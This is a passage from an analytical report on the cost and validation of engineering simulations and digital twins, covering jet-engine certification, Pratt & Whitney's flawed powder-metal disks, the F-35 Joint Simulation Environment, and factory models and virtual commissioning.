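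These estimates are for a flat plate, and the formulas behind them hold for Reynolds numbers between one million and one billion. When a blade is close to stalling, the air separates from its surface. For this kind of flow, *Reynolds number dependence of length scales governing turbulent flow separation* (2024) proposes that the grid for a wall-modelled simulation must grow as Re^(4/3), or about 22 times for a tenfold rise in Reynolds number. Wall models still need much less computation than the alternative, but the saving is smaller in the conditions that matter most for safety.

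### Exascale simulations of fans and wings

In *Towards Sustainable Aviation*, Priebe and Karve report a large-eddy simulation of one complete blade from an open fan, a new type of engine whose fan has no casing. They ran it on Frontier, an exascale computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. The simulation resolved the flow near the blade's surface at the Reynolds number of real flight, whereas earlier work had used the lower values typical of wind tunnels. It came years before a development programme would normally reach full-scale flight tests.

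The next step is to simulate the fan mounted on a wing. ALCF's *High-Fidelity Simulations of Open Fan/Wing Integration for Sustainable Aviation* describes a 2025 project by GE Aerospace, Boeing and NASA whose simulations need tens of billions of cells. According to Aerospace Testing International, the whole project received 840,000 supercomputing hours. If these are node-hours, the usual unit for such awards, they would occupy all of Frontier for nearly four days. The team plans to use the results to correct design models that need less computing. This improves the design models but doesn't validate them in the full sense, because it compares one model with another.

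*HiLiftAeroML* (2026) reports the computing time for individual simulations, although they model a whole aircraft with its flaps and slats extended, not an engine. The researchers ran about 1,850 wall-modelled simulations, each on 32 graphics processors (GPUs). These used about 800,000 GPU-hours in total, an average of 432 per run, or about 13.5 hours on 32 GPUs. Runs ranged from 24 GPU-hours to 3,161, the longest taking about four days. Most of the variation came from the angle at which the wing met the air. The flow settled quickly at small angles, but steep ones required simulating up to 13 times as long a period to get a stable average.

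Simulating a complete engine is a much larger problem. Researchers have linked simulations of all the main components, and *A Coupled CFD Framework for Combustor Turbine Interaction in a Research Aeroengine* (2025) cites several examples, including one of General Electric's GE90. But *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) still describes a time-dependent simulation of a complete engine, with its aerodynamics and heat transfer, as a grand challenge that NASA has set. The paper's own simulation used 1.69 billion grid elements for a row of high-pressure turbine blades.

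Combustion makes the problem harder because chemical reactions are so fast. *Domain decomposition for data-driven reduced modeling of large-scale systems* (2023) includes a simulation of an experimental rocket combustor with 136 million cells and time steps of about a nanosecond. Simulating one millisecond of operation took about a million processor-hours. At that rate, one second would take about seven years on the 16,060 cores used. Larger grids are possible where the geometry is simpler. *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (2025) describes a method for simulating rocket exhaust, which has no rotating blades or narrow gaps at blade tips, on up to 100 trillion grid points.

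More simulation has not yet ended testing. GE Aerospace (2025) says it has won more than 3 million supercomputing hours since 2022. Over roughly the same period, its programme with the French manufacturer Safran to develop the open fan completed more than 250 tests.

### Tests that still need a real engine

In two of the best-known certification tests, engineers deliberately damage or destroy the engine. In a blade-release test, they run the engine at its maximum permitted speed and break off a fan blade, usually with a small explosive charge. The casing must contain the debris, and the engine must run for at least 15 seconds, or until the damage shuts it down, without catching fire or tearing loose from its mountings. In bird-ingestion tests, engineers fire birds of set weights into a running engine. After ingesting medium-sized birds, the engine must still deliver at least 75% of its thrust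 and keep running for about 20 minutes.

US rules let analysis replace part of this work. They require two blade-release tests, one for the compressor or fan and one for the turbine. A manufacturer may substitute analysis for whichever test would unbalance the engine less, if the analysis is based on rig tests, component tests or service experience and is shown to be equivalent to the test. The other test still needs a real engine. A manufacturer can also skip the test with a single large bird by showing that the blade-release test is harsher. In both cases analysis extends the result of a physical test to a milder event, which requires much less trust in the model than predicting the harsher event without a test.

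More generally, in draft guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists ground tests, flight tests, analysis and similarity to an earlier design as ways to show that a product complies. The agency wants applicants to describe their method in enough detail to show that they will collect all the necessary data, and to state the assumptions they make in applying it.

NASA has studied how to move more of this work onto computers. Its 83-page report, *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery and colleagues, 2021), sets out a vision for the following twenty years. Alonso, one of the report's nine authors, told Aerospace America that in many of the situations a regulator asks about, models aren't accurate enough to replace flight tests and nobody knows their margin of error. The unknown margin of error may be the more serious problem. If a model predicts a load at 90%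 of the permitted limit and its error is at most 5%, the design passes. If the error could be 15%, or nobody knows what it is, the prediction can't establish whether the design passes. Replacing the test therefore requires uncertainty quantification.

The evidence must also match the context of use. Aerospace America gives the example of showing that an aircraft remains stable after losing an engine at a particular speed, altitude and bank angle. GlobalSpec's *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021) describes recommended practices that may in some cases allow more analysis and fewer flight tests.

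Manufacturers rarely publish the cost of a single certification test, but a blade-release test takes months of preparation and uses up at least one expensive engine. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2015 that Pratt & Whitney's whole geared turbofan programme had taken almost thirty years and $10 billion. Most of that money went to things other than models, so the total is only an upper limit on the cost of the modelling. But part of it paid for the rigs and test engines that made the models trustworthy, and a project without that hardware would need another source of evidence.

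### What sensors can tell a twin about an engine in service

Dust and heat wear down an engine in service in ways that depend on the airline's routes and pilots. Manufacturers therefore keep a digital twin of each engine, often a cycle model with adjustable values for the health of each component. Sensors measure shaft speeds, fuel flow, vibration, and temperatures and pressures at several points along the gas path. After a flight, software compares these readings with the model's predictions and adjusts the health values to reduce the difference.

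For small changes, the relationship is

change in sensor readings = H × change in component health,

where H is a table of sensitivities that engineers calculate from the cycle model. If the compressor becomes 2% less efficient, for example, it needs about 2% more power for the same job, and the engine burns more fuel and runs hotter. A worn turbine also makes it run hotter, so one thermometer can't distinguish between them. An engine with five rotating components and two health values for each has ten unknowns, often more than it has suitable sensors. Many combinations of wear then fit the readings equally well, and the software has to choose between them with assumptions about how engines usually age.

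The main use of such a twin is to plan maintenance. An engine has to come off the wing when its exhaust gets too hot at take-off, so the twin tracks how far the exhaust temperature is below the limit. If that margin is 30 degrees and shrinks by 4 degrees every thousand flights, the engine has about 7,500 flights left. If the true rate is anywhere from 3 to 5 degrees, it has between 6,000 and 10,000. That is accurate enough to book a workshop and order parts. A wrong forecast costs money but endangers no one, because the airline keeps measuring the temperature.

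Published accuracy figures for predictions of remaining engine life are weaker evidence than they look. Many come from C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset in which both the engines and their wear are simulated. A good score shows that one program can recover the wear another program generated, but it is little evidence that the first would work on a real engine, such as one that has flown through desert dust for five years.

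A twin of this kind also cannot detect some of the most dangerous faults. A microscopic flaw inside a metal disk doesn't change the exhaust temperature or fuel flow, and the disk can perform perfectly until it breaks.

### Pratt & Whitney's contaminated powder metal

The disks, or hubs, at the centre of a compressor or turbine carry the blades and spin at thousands of revolutions a minute. An engine casing can stop a loose blade, but it can't reliably stop a large piece of disk. Manufacturers therefore predict how many flights a disk can make before a crack becomes dangerous, and retire it well before then.

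A standard formula for the growth of a crack of length a on each flight is

growth per flight = C × (S√(πa))ᵐ,

where S is the range of stress during the flight, and C and m come from tests on metal samples. With m = 3, a typical value for metals, the number of flights until the disk breaks is roughly proportional to 1/√a for the starting flaw. A flaw four times as long halves the life. Structural models supply the stress and the laboratory supplies C and m, but the size of the starting flaw is an assumption about how clean the factory was.

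Pratt & Whitney makes many of these disks by pressing and forging powdered nickel alloy. Contamination in the powder can remain in the finished part and start a crack. In March 2020, a turbine disk in an Airbus A321 engine broke up and its debris pierced the engine's cowling. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2023) describes what followed. Investigators blamed a manufacturing flaw, and the FAA ordered airlines to remove certain disks. In 2021 Pratt identified a different group of at-risk disks in its newer geared turbofans, and in 2022 it identified another. That December, a compressor rotor failed in a geared turbofan on an A320neo, and the crew abandoned the take-off.

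Pratt then reviewed its production records and the parts that airlines had returned, and re-evaluated its method of analysis. It found that some turbine hubs could fail much earlier than it had calculated. It had made wrong assumptions about which parts contained dangerous flaws and how long those parts would last. The FAA's directives don't give the flaw sizes behind either calculation, but they do show how much the range of suspect parts grew. In August 2023 the FAA ordered inspections within 30 days for an estimated 20 engines on US aircraft. By March 2024, FAA (2024) covered 430 US engines and five types of part, made from powder produced between November 2015 and September 2021.

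Worldwide, the numbers were much larger. Hartford Business Journal reports that Pratt's parent company, RTX, first said up to 1,200 engines would need early removal within nine to twelve months. RTX later announced a plan that included 600 to 700 removals for shop visits between 2023 and 2026. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some engines twice.

One wrong assumption in a model cost about as much as a large scientific instrument, though the amount depends on who is counting. The FAA's itemised estimates for the 430 US engines add up to about $152 million, of which inspections account for only $2.9 million. The rest is for replacing parts, at prices the FAA reduced to allow for the life the parts had already used. RTX (2023) recorded a $5.4 billion charge against its sales in a single quarter, which covers the worldwide fleet and includes compensation for airlines whose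 aircraft stood idle. IndustryWeek's *RTX Engine Issue to Hit Profit by Up to $3.5 Billion* measures the same loss by its expected effect on the company's operating profit.

Very few of the parts seem to have been defective. According to an investor newsletter, Simply Safe Dividends' *RTX's Dividend Growth Trajectory Unlikely to Be Impacted by Engine Issues*, Pratt had carried out more than 3,000 inspections by mid-2023 and needed to replace less than 1% of the parts. The newsletter is a weak source, but a low rate would explain why the flaw was so hard to find and so expensive to fix. Laboratory tests on a few dozen samples could easily miss a flaw that affects one part in several hundred. Once Pratt knew about the flaw, it couldn't tell from the records which parts had it, so it had to treat them all as suspect.

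The new limits work like a sound over-approximation. They allow for a serious flaw in every affected part, so airlines have to replace parts early. One type of turbine hub can make 3,800 flights after an inspection in one group of engines but only 2,800 in another. Airlines asked for credit when a part had spent time in both groups, and the FAA agreed to a calculation that gives it. JetBlue also asked for extra flights, arguing that its engines climb in a gentler mode that reduces stress. The FAA declined to build this into the rule, but said that an airline could apply separately with data showing an acceptable level of safety. A more detailed model of each engine could therefore recover some of the lost flights, if someone paid for the evidence.

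Turning the analysis into rules also introduced a mistake. The FAA published proposed limits on 12 December 2023, and Pratt then reported an error that would have left some turbine hubs in service significantly longer than was safe. The FAA withdrew the proposal and issued a corrected one 16 days later.

The consequences were still spreading in 2026, when the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney RTX Corporation* (2026) ordered repeated inspections of 124 engines from the much older PW4000 family, where a single replacement hub can cost $910,000. One member of the public asked the FAA to require laboratory tests on samples from suspect batches and to look beyond the listed serial numbers. The FAA refused, saying Pratt had improved its processes and identified every group of parts at risk. That may be right, since Pratt now has far more inspection results than it had in 2020, but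 the lists from 2020, 2021 and 2022 each turned out to be too short.

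## The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The US Defense Department could not test the F-35, a stealth fighter, against the air defences that mattered most, because other countries own them. It therefore built an air combat simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE). Pilots had to fly 64 test missions in it before the department would decide on full-rate production. In 2015 the F-35 programme office expected to finish the simulator in 2017, but pilots did not fly the missions until September 2023.

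### Why the test ranges were not enough

Before a new aircraft enters full-rate production, military pilots fly it in missions that resemble combat. The Pentagon calls this operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office Congress created in 1983, approves the test plan and reports the results.

F-35 pilots flew many of these missions over ranges in Nevada and California, where ground emulators imitated the signals of enemy radars. The programme had 16 of these emulators. The plan also required missions against newer and more numerous systems than the ranges could provide. DOT&E wrote in 2020 that the aircraft could be evaluated adequately only in the simulator or in combat against a well-armed opponent.

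Smith (2018) added in a Navy briefing, *Joint Simulation Environment*, that testers could no longer predict a theatre-wide battle by scaling up small encounters. Knowing that two F-35s can evade two radars does little to help predict how eight would fare against dozens of radars that share data.

According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2022, the 64 simulated missions made up 42% of all mission trials. F-35s defended against enemy aircraft in 11 of them and against cruise missiles in 22. The other 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The simulator replaced the harsher tests, whereas in civil engine certification analysis replaces the milder of two. This requires more trust in the model, because there are no flights under the same conditions to compare it with.

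### What the simulator contains

The core of the JSE is "F-35 In-A-Box", Lockheed Martin's digital model of the aircraft. It runs the fighter's own software and connects it to models of the radar, cameras, radios and aerodynamics. Engineers therefore don't have to guess how the software will combine signals from different sensors, but the model has to be updated when the software changes.

Smith describes a simulated battlefield around the F-35, designed to hold thousands of aircraft, ships, missiles, vehicles and soldiers, with terrain, weather, smoke and changing daylight. It included 17 detailed models of surface-to-air missile systems. US intelligence centres supplied models of opposing radars and weapons. Experts wrote default behaviours for the computer-controlled forces, and users could change these without editing the code.

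Pilots fly the simulated F-35s and can fly some of the opposing aircraft. The Navy's facility at Patuxent River, Maryland, had 14 cockpits, each inside a projection dome five metres across. Eight were for F-35s, and the other six could represent F-35s or other aircraft, friendly or hostile. Because people are flying in it, the simulation has to run in real time, so engineers can't make it more detailed by letting it run for days, as they can when simulating airflow over a turbine blade.

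### The contractor's simulator and the restart

The JSE was the second attempt. POGO's *The F-35* (2016), by a group that monitors US government spending, traces the first to 2001, when Lockheed's engineers began work on the Verification Simulator, or VSim. In 2010, after the F-35 programme was restructured, VSim gained $250 million in funding. The programme office considered having the government build it, but in 2011 left the job with Lockheed.

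By late 2015, the team had collected less than 10% of the planned comparison points from flight tests, and most of those showed significant differences between VSim and the aircraft. Lockheed had also sharply raised its price for finishing the work. The programme office moved the project to a government team led by Naval Air Systems Command. The new simulator kept Lockheed's model of the aircraft, so POGO exaggerated when it wrote that the project was starting again from scratch. Carlson (2017), in *Lockheed Martin awarded contract for F-35 simulation software*, reported that Lockheed was awarded a further $50.8 million to develop, integrate and support simulation models.

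DOT&E warned at the time of the transfer that the Navy and the programme office had badly underestimated the work, and it was right. In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2021, DOT&E calculated that the schedule had slipped by nearly a year for every year since 2015. Part of the delay was contractual. Aviation Week's *F-35 JSE Delay Due To Dispute With Lockheed, DOD Says* reports that the team started slowly because the government and Lockheed disagreed over how to proceed.

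The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported a more basic problem in March 2021. In August 2020, the programme office had found that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities, and that testers could not use it until engineers had fixed it. Three research institutes completed an independent review in May 2021 and concluded that the project needed more money, more staff and stronger support from everyone involved. In December 2021, the trials still had no official date.

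Pilots completed the scored trials on 21 September 2023, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*. That was three years later than once planned. DOT&E published its evaluation in February 2024, and the Defense Department approved full-rate production in March.

No public figure covers the whole cost. The $250 million for VSim and the $50.8 million from 2017 may overlap, and neither includes the full cost of the government's own staff and buildings. Dalrymple's comparison of a world model with the Large Hadron Collider implies a budget of roughly $5 billion. The $250 million for VSim is 5% of that, and it did not produce a finished simulator of one aircraft's missions.

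### How the simulator won accreditation

Accreditation covered only the 64 trials. To decide whether the JSE was good enough for them, the team had to compare it with real flights, part by part and then as a whole.

POGO describes a typical comparison. A pilot flies over a range equipped with several radars and missile systems. The aircraft detects them and responds, perhaps by warning the pilot or jamming a signal, while instruments record what happens. Engineers then recreate the flight in the simulator and compare the two records. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulated aircraft detects a radar at 60 kilometres and the real one did so at 40. The engineers then have to find out whether the error is in the sensor model, the radar model or the terrain model. If the simulated and real results are similar over many flights, that is evidence that the simulator is valid for conditions like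 those on the range.

The team documented the evidence for each component in a separate package. By October 2022, the accreditation authority had rated 74% of the packages as likely to pass, and the team was concentrating on whether the models worked correctly together. As with power grids, models that are accurate individually can be inaccurate when combined, and DOT&E expected this stage to reveal new faults.

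The team also sorted known faults by whether they could invalidate a trial. Only two remained on its "must-fix" list in late October 2022, but getting the simulator accepted took almost another year. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2023, 65 deficiencies against the simulator's requirements were still open when scored testing began. They affected the models of the F-35, the battlefield, and friendly and opposing forces.

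On 1 September 2023, the F-35 programme's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" for the operational test. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds for its deficiencies, judged the testing would be adequate and approved the remaining trials. DOT&E's annual reports give the number of deficiencies but not how far simulated flights differed from real ones, so outsiders can't tell how much the limitations matter.

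Accreditation also leaves the uncertainty that comes from running few trials. Suppose the F-35s had succeeded in all 11 trials against enemy aircraft. If those trials were independent and equally difficult, and the simulator were perfect, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate was at least 76%, since 0.76^11 is about 0.05. Success in all 64 trials would raise that figure to about 95%. This is useful evidence for deciding whether to buy aircraft, but a safety guarantee for an AI system would usually require a much lower chance of failure.

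### How much of the delay came from validation

Building the simulator took roughly the first half of the eight years. In its report for 2019, DOT&E described good progress in the second half of that year towards completing the integration of F-35 In-A-Box with the simulated air defences, and thought both were likely to meet the test requirements. Checking and correcting the simulator then took almost four years, from the end of 2019 until September 2023, while the trials took less than three weeks.

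The division is only approximate, because engineers kept having to return to building during validation. The discovery of August 2020, for example, led to repairs that needed further checks. In December 2021 DOT&E still listed development, validation and accreditation as unfinished. Even so, the simulator was nearly integrated in 2019, several years before most of the work was over.

The simulator's share of the F-35's overall delay is harder to judge. GAO probably overstated it in April 2022, when it testified that full-rate production was more than ten years late and attributed the delay largely to the simulator. The last real missile trial had to wait for corrected aircraft software until June 2021, so the test could not have finished before then even with a perfect simulator. After that, only the simulated trials remained, and they took another 27 months.

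Meanwhile the department kept buying aircraft. GAO reported in 2022 that the department planned to buy up to 152 a year without the full-rate production decision. By the end of September 2023, Lockheed had produced 628 for the US services, not counting those reserved for development tests. The simulator's evidence therefore came too late to influence most of those purchases, although it could still affect tactics, upgrades and later orders.

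### Upgrades through 2026

The accredited simulator represented the F-35 with one version of its software. In 2020 the programme planned to release new software every six months. DOT&E wanted the JSE ready for accreditation with each release, but found little effort to collect the flight data this would require.

The first major update has taken much longer than six months. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* for 2025, engineers began integrating a new aircraft model in August 2024. They planned to have an initial version by the end of 2025, continue validation through September 2026, and obtain accreditation early in the US fiscal year starting in October 2026. On that schedule, integration takes about 15 months and the remaining validation about a year more. The report also gives July to September 2027 as the target for accreditation at both of the simulator's sites, so some of the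 work may take longer.

The update represents a software version that first flew in December 2021, almost five years before even the earlier date. That version is for aircraft with the older onboard computers. By September 2025, Lockheed had delivered 158 aircraft with newer computers, though none of those delivered to the US services was ready for combat. After the current update, the programme planned to fund only two more releases of F-35 In-A-Box under its initial modernisation contract, while DOT&E wanted one for each new set of capabilities.

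Some of the delay again had causes other than engineering. DOT&E reported that licensing problems with Lockheed's aircraft model had slowed the upgrades. A government laboratory can own the cockpits, the network and the simulated battlefield and still have to negotiate before it can update the aircraft model.

The Air Force is also expanding the system. Its second site, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, was due to open with up to 12 F-35 cockpits and four for the F-22, another stealth fighter. HigherGov's *Joint Simulation Environment* lists a $46.5 million request in fiscal 2026 for simulator hardware and software. In Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation*, the commander of the service's operational test centre said the JSE could support testing and training for all future programmes. Each new test use still needs its own comparison with flight data.

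### Opponents that engineers cannot measure

Engineers can check the simulated F-35 against a real one, but they have to rely on intelligence and expert judgement for the simulated enemy commander, because the war they would check it against has not happened.

Flights over a test range only partly solve this problem. If a simulated radar detects the F-35 at the same distance as a radar emulator in Nevada, the simulator has reproduced the emulator. But the emulator is presumably also based on intelligence about foreign radars. If that intelligence is wrong, both can contain the same error and still agree.

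An enemy's equipment is easier to model than its tactics. Physics limits how sharply a missile can turn, and an intelligence service can record a radar's signals from a distance. But a commander can decide at any time to switch the radars off and wait, and may do so because the F-35 is poorly prepared for it.

The difference appears in a simple formula for the chance that a mission succeeds:

P(success) = Σ P(b) × P(success | b),

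where b stands for each tactic the opponent might use. More simulated missions can improve the estimate of P(success | b), provided that the equipment models are right. They say nothing about P(b), the chance that the opponent will choose tactic b. Suppose the F-35 succeeds 90% of the time against tactic A and 50% of the time against tactic B, and analysts think the opponent will choose A four times out of five. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. If the opponent learns that B works better and always uses it, the real figure is 50%, even though the simulator predicted the result of each tactic correctly.

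A proof would not need an estimate of P(b) if it required success against every tactic on a list, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for people in general. But the list would have to include tactics that nobody has thought of yet. Allowing any action within the physical limits of the equipment would cover those tactics, but it would also allow improbable combinations, such as every missile crew guessing the aircraft's route correctly. Few missions could pass that test. Civil pilots can also surprise an AI air traffic controller, but they are not looking for ways to defeat it.

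## Factories: production-line models and virtual commissioning

A factory's owner can measure nearly everything in it, and a model of the factory doesn't have to predict an enemy's decisions. Engineers chose the machines and the order of work, so they already know most of the rules the model has to follow. They use two main kinds of model. Discrete-event models simulate parts moving through the plant to predict its output. Virtual commissioning connects the real control software to a simulated line, so programmers can find faults before the real line is running.

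### Two machines and a technician

A discrete-event model treats production as a series of events, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. The program keeps a list of upcoming events, jumps to the next one, updates the state of the line and schedules any events that follow from it. For times that vary, such as the length of a repair, it draws a random value from a distribution engineers have fitted to the plant's records.

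Consider a line in which machine A passes each part to machine B. Each machine takes one minute per part, breaks down on average once in every 90 minutes of running, and is then out of action for 10 minutes. With no room to store parts between the machines, a breakdown of either one stops both. For every 90 minutes of running, the line makes 90 parts and loses 20 minutes to repairs, so its output is

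90 parts / 110 minutes = 49.1 parts an hour.

Now suppose the maintenance log for B records only repair time and leaves out the 10 minutes spent waiting for the technician to arrive. B is really down for 20 minutes each time, so the line makes 90 parts in 120 minutes, or 45 an hour, and the model's forecast is 9% too high.

Storage between the machines changes which errors affect the output forecast. With unlimited storage, A can keep working while B is down, and the slower machine determines the line's long-run output. A can make 54 parts an hour and B only 49.1. If A's repairs took 15 minutes instead of 10, A could still make 51.4, so this error in the repair time would not change the forecast. Real lines have limited storage, and their output falls between what they would make with no storage and with unlimited storage. No simple formula gives the output of a long line, so engineers simulate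 it.

Even a model of this small line needs a cycle time, a breakdown rate and a repair time for each machine, plus the size of the store. Breakdowns are frequent, so repair data accumulate quickly. If repair times follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption, 100 repairs are enough to estimate their average to within about 20%, with 95% confidence. B would supply 100 repairs in 200 hours, or less than 13 days of two eight-hour shifts. The water tank's owner, by contrast, needed three hundred years of observation to show that failures almost never happened.

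### Finding and cleaning the data

Skoogh and Johansson (2009), in *Mapping of Time-Consumption During Input Data Management Activities*, asked members of 15 discrete-event simulation projects at Nordic plants how they spent their time. Input data took 31% of project time on average. Half of that went on collecting the data, about a tenth on finding out what data the plant already had, and another tenth on analysing and preparing it. These are participants' own estimates, but the 31% average falls within the 10–40% range reported in earlier work.

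Only one of the 15 projects had all its data at the start, and it spent 12% of its time on this phase, the lowest share of any. Two projects started with no data. Collecting process times took less than a week where the plant already recorded them and slightly more than three weeks where someone had to measure them by hand.

Much of the difficulty lay in interpreting the records. Engineers had to decide when a machine's cycle began and ended, and pick out the relevant stoppages from everything the plant's computers had logged. Leaving out the wait for the technician is an error of this kind. In a later survey, *Input data management in simulation*, Skoogh, Perera and Johansson found that around 80% of simulation users still handled input data largely by hand.

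These models represent people mostly as numbers. Operators appear as staffing plans, shifts and breaks, maintenance crews as repair times, and suppliers as a pattern of arriving parts. In the Nordic projects, staffing plans, shifts and breaks took only about 7% of the input-data phase, while breakdown data, which include repair times, took 32%, and production planning data, which include the arrival of parts, took 19%. These numbers describe how people behaved under past conditions. If a plant cuts its technicians from three to two, the old repair times will be too short unless the model includes the technicians themselves and makes broken machines queue for them. Similarly, a delivery pattern from a quiet year won't show that a supplier is about to go bankrupt.

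### Real control software on a simulated line

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads a machine's sensors and switches its motors and valves. PLC programmers have traditionally done much of their debugging on the factory floor while commissioning a new line, when the machines are already in place and every day of delay is expensive.

*Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (Diekmann, Nitzler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory production line. At its first station, one cylinder stops a passing carrier, another releases a single shell from a stack, and a third lowers the shell onto the carrier. Sensors detect when a carrier is present and when the stack is empty. In virtual commissioning, the controller sends its commands to a 3D model of the station instead of the real one. The model moves the simulated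 cylinders and returns the sensor signals that the real station would produce, and the controller then takes its next step.

Programmers can also simulate a carrier that never arrives. Such tests are valuable because the most frequent fault in this kind of software is a missing response to a state that nobody had defined, according to research cited in *Virtual Commissioning of Industrial Control Systems* (Schamp, Van De Ginste and colleagues, 2019).

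Building the model takes a lot of labour because the control program and the mechanical design are made in separate tools with incompatible data formats. An engineer has to match each of the program's variables to the right simulated sensor or motor. Diekmann and colleagues had AI agents suggest these matches. *PLCWorld* (2026) uses simulated plants to test control programs written by AI models.

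In virtual commissioning, someone usually has to run each scenario and watch, so a team can't be sure it has checked every requirement. Schamp and colleagues propose that engineers define the permitted states and transitions for each part of the line, and that software then monitor the simulation for violations. This list works much like a safety specification, but the software can find violations only in the scenarios that are simulated. Formal verification would cover every case in its model. Researchers have applied it to PLC programs for years, usually after translating the program into a formal language that few automation engineers know.

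### How much virtual commissioning saves

The published savings are large, but few of them come from controlled comparisons. Schamp and colleagues report an earlier small-scale experiment in which virtual commissioning cut the time needed on the real equipment by 73%. It also improved the software's quality by 31%, judged by the requirements the software met before work on the real equipment began. Measuring the saving in a real project is much harder, because no company commissions the same plant twice. *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006) describes one way to avoid this problem, in which two groups of programmers wrote control software for the same plant and only one group used virtual commissioning.

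Shahim and Møller (2016), in *Economic Justification of Virtual Commissioning in Automation Industry*, interviewed people at five Danish companies. Interviewees reported a 50% cut in on-site hours and a start-up period that fell from four months to three. The companies had "no exact numbers" for what the modelling had cost but were convinced it was a good investment. Xcelgo, which sells virtual commissioning, initiated the research.

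Shahim and Møller also list earlier results, which range from 15–25% off total installation time to a 75% cut in planned time on site. These percentages have different bases, and a large cut in one stage can reduce the total cost only slightly. In a customer story from Siemens, which sells the software, the Spanish firm Ingemat claims 40% less on-site debugging but only 10% lower overall cost. Ingemat also says that testing a zone of up to ten robots takes two to three weeks once a technician has set up the virtual environment.

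*Development and Validation of Digital Twin Behavioural Model for Virtual Commissioning* (2025) says that reported savings from virtual commissioning are often anecdotal or limited to specific projects, and that the models are bespoke and hard to reuse. Manufacturers may have similar doubts. Silicon Saxony's *Saxon machine manufacturers often do not yet take advantage of virtual commissioning* (2024) reports a survey where over 90% of companies knew of the method, but many had not yet adopted it.

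### What companies pay for factory twins

*Economics of Digital Twins* (Thomas, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains the broadest collection of prices. They come from market researchers, consultants and surveys.

| What the money buys | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Software for one user | $600–800 |
| Development of a twin application for a small company | $20,000–45,000 |
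| Development of a twin application for a large company | $75,000–90,000 |
| Twin of a high-tech factory or laboratory building of 300,000 square feet | $510,000–720,000 |
| A company's total spending on twins, for 86% of 300 US executives surveyed | $1 million or more a year |

The application prices seem to leave out sensors and the work of standardising data. The factory figure is for a model of a building rather than of production, and most of its benefits come from operating and maintaining that building. The model would take nine years to pay for itself. None of the figures shows how much companies spend on validation. Even so, several times the highest of these building and application prices would still be far less than the $250 million spent on the F-35's unfinished first simulator.

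Thomas argues that the cost of a twin depends on its accuracy, its precision and the number of different questions it can answer. Cost rises ever more steeply as these increase, while the benefits eventually level off, so beyond some point another dollar of modelling saves less than a dollar. Sometimes extra precision is worth nothing. For example, once a model is good enough to design a bolt that fits its nut, better predictions of the thread won't sell more bolts. Thomas also cites an estimate that a twin for operating a planned US fighter aircraft would cost too much to be feasible, and suggests that a less ambitious model might still be worth its cost.

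A factory owner can stop adding detail to a model at the most profitable level, because the remaining errors cost money and the owner has already weighed that cost. A developer who needs a safety guarantee must reduce the remaining error until it is small enough for the guarantee, even if that costs more than the factory would ever save.

BMW, one of the largest users, has twins of more than 30 production sites, according to Schmerbeck's *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*, a June 2025 company press release. Before launching a new car, BMW checks whether the body will hit anything on its way along the line. Staff used to guide a real body through the plant, often over several weekends, and sometimes had to empty and clean the paint shop's dipping tanks first. BMW says the check now takes three days of simulation instead of almost four weeks. It also projects that its virtual factories will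 cut production planning costs by up to 30%, but does not say what they cost to build. The collision check is easy to validate because it depends on shapes that BMW can scan.

### How a changed line makes the model wrong

Plants already count the parts they make, so comparing a production model with reality is cheap. A common measure is the root mean square error:

error = √(average of (predicted − measured)²).

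*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) describes a twin of a car-parts line that used a version of this measure. When the error in the number of parts exceeded a set threshold, the developers updated the model's parameters.

The threshold is hard to set because output varies by chance from shift to shift. In the two-machine example without storage, the faulty model predicts 393 parts per eight-hour shift, while the real line averages 360. If running and repair times are exponentially distributed, the real line's output has a standard deviation of about 47 parts per shift, so a gap of 33 parts in one shift is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Averaging over 20 shifts reduces the standard deviation to about 11 parts, which makes the gap clear. At two shifts a day, planners would rely on the wrong model for two working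 weeks while collecting that data.

A model can also predict the right output for the wrong reasons. If B actually stops for 20 minutes every 90 minutes, a model in which it stops for 10 minutes every 45 minutes still gives the correct 45 parts an hour. But that model would exaggerate the value of a small store, because room for ten parts lets A work through all of a 10-minute stop and only half of a 20-minute one. Agreement on output therefore validates the model for forecasting output, but not for decisions about storage, which are a different context of use.

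Changes to the plant can quickly undo this work. Moving the technician's workshop closer to B would shorten B's stops the next morning, and the old records would be misleading. Overbeck, Le Louarn and colleagues (2022) write in *Comprehensive Validation Metrics and Precise Updating of Digital Twins of Production Systems* that many companies invest heavily in a model, use it briefly and then change the line, which leaves the model outdated. BMW alone planned to bring more than 40 new or updated vehicles into production between mid-2025 and 2027.

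### Twins that update themselves

A twin that updates automatically has to detect that the line has changed, find new parameters and check that they are better. Mertens and Denil demonstrated the first two steps on a gantry crane of the kind used in ports. Their method compares the twin with data from normal operation and, when the two diverge, re-estimates the parameters from past data. As with power grids, engineers can usually check the twin only under conditions that happen to occur.

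The third step has received less attention. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), which uses industrial 3D printing as its case study, finds that methods for checking an updated model while the system is running "remain scarce". Frequent updates can also cause overfitting, where the model adjusts to noise in the latest data and then predicts worse.

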